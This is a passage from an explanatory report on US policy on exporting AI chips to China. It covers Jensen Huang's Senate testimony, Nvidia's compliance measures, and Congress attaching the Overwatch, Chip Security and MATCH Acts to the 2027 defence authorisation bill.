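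In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued, as principles for export policy, that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The second principle is close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had opposed, but Huang did not call for making it law. He said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

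At the hearing he also argued that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to a summary of press reports in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). He had made the same argument in April. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which gave the senators little reason to think that selling older chips would also stop the illegal trade.

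Huang defended Nvidia's conduct in carefully limited terms, writing that he did not believe it had supplied restricted chips to any buyer it thought was passing them to China or would do so. That could be true even if a customer Nvidia trusted had diverted thousands of chips. He said Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and deployed software to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

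Both parties criticised Huang. The chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", and called the issue a rare case of bipartisanship. His opening statement was about smuggling, intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren also blamed the government, asking why it had let Huang put national security at risk. She accused him and his "friends in the Trump administration" of standing to profit.

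The term "advanced chips" is vague enough to obscure the remaining disagreement. Scott used it on the same day he approved a bill under which China can still buy H200s. Warren said she had never met a Democrat or Republican who wanted China's military to use American AI. That is probably true, but supporters of the H200 sales deny that the sales would lead to such use.

The hearing also showed how far apart Congress and the White House were. Trump had called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Meanwhile, the Republican-chaired committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to appear on 17 December. Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors too. Mast's release of the licensing records in November had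 already put the Commerce Department under pressure.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so it is a good place to attach measures that might fail on their own. In July 2026, Senate managers prepared an amendment that would add to the bill the Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with significant support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

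Scott gave his approval on the day of the hearing, and it was the last that congressional leaders needed to include the bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The scandal over Huang probably helped, but the coalition had been working on these bills for months before he stepped down.

The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), one from each party, released the negotiated text on 8 December. It combined a bill their committee had approved in June with one the House had passed in July. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 9 December, the bill was not law. Techkoll mentions concern that leaders could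 tie the bill to a stopgap spending measure, which might raise the risk of a government shutdown.

Banks described the chip provisions in a statement carried by WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). They would:

- ban the most advanced chips for countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- require an individual licence for each export of less advanced chips, with no blanket approvals;
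- require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before it approves such a licence, that the sale will not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access.

These certifications closely follow the conditions in BIS's January rule. Banks's summary includes no requirement like the earlier one to show that a sale would not reduce America's advantage in computing power. It also doesn't list the cancellation of existing licences, which would have voided Nvidia's approvals for hundreds of thousands of undelivered H200s. If the summary is complete on these points, Congress has kept the ban on new chips and made it much easier for BIS to license old ones than the first Overwatch text would have.

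Banks presents the result as support for Trump's policy, which is largely accurate because the provisions would put into law a line the administration drew itself. They would still limit Trump, because a president can change a BIS rule far more easily than a statute. If he signed the bill in late December 2026 and the 18 months ran from that day, he could not approve Blackwell sales until mid-2028. Until then, BIS could not move the most valuable chips below the line the way it moved the H200.

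The final votes will be a poor measure of opinion on chips, since members will also be voting on military pay, ships and aircraft. A veto would be a poor measure too. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse, including Meeks's bill to ban H200 sales, but he and Warren can reintroduce their proposals as members of the majority. Democrats will be able to hold hearings, demand licensing records and bring an H200 ban to a vote. Passing a ban will be much harder, because it would probably need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

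Ricketts sponsored a bill that would have kept the H200 out of China, and Mast advised against selling it, but both later backed versions of the Overwatch Act that allow BIS to license it. By mid-2028, Blackwell will be about four years old, slightly older than Hopper was when Trump agreed to sell the H200. The parties will then have to decide whether Blackwell still counts as a new chip, which would be a more direct choice for Republicans such as Ricketts and Mast than the one they faced in January 2026.
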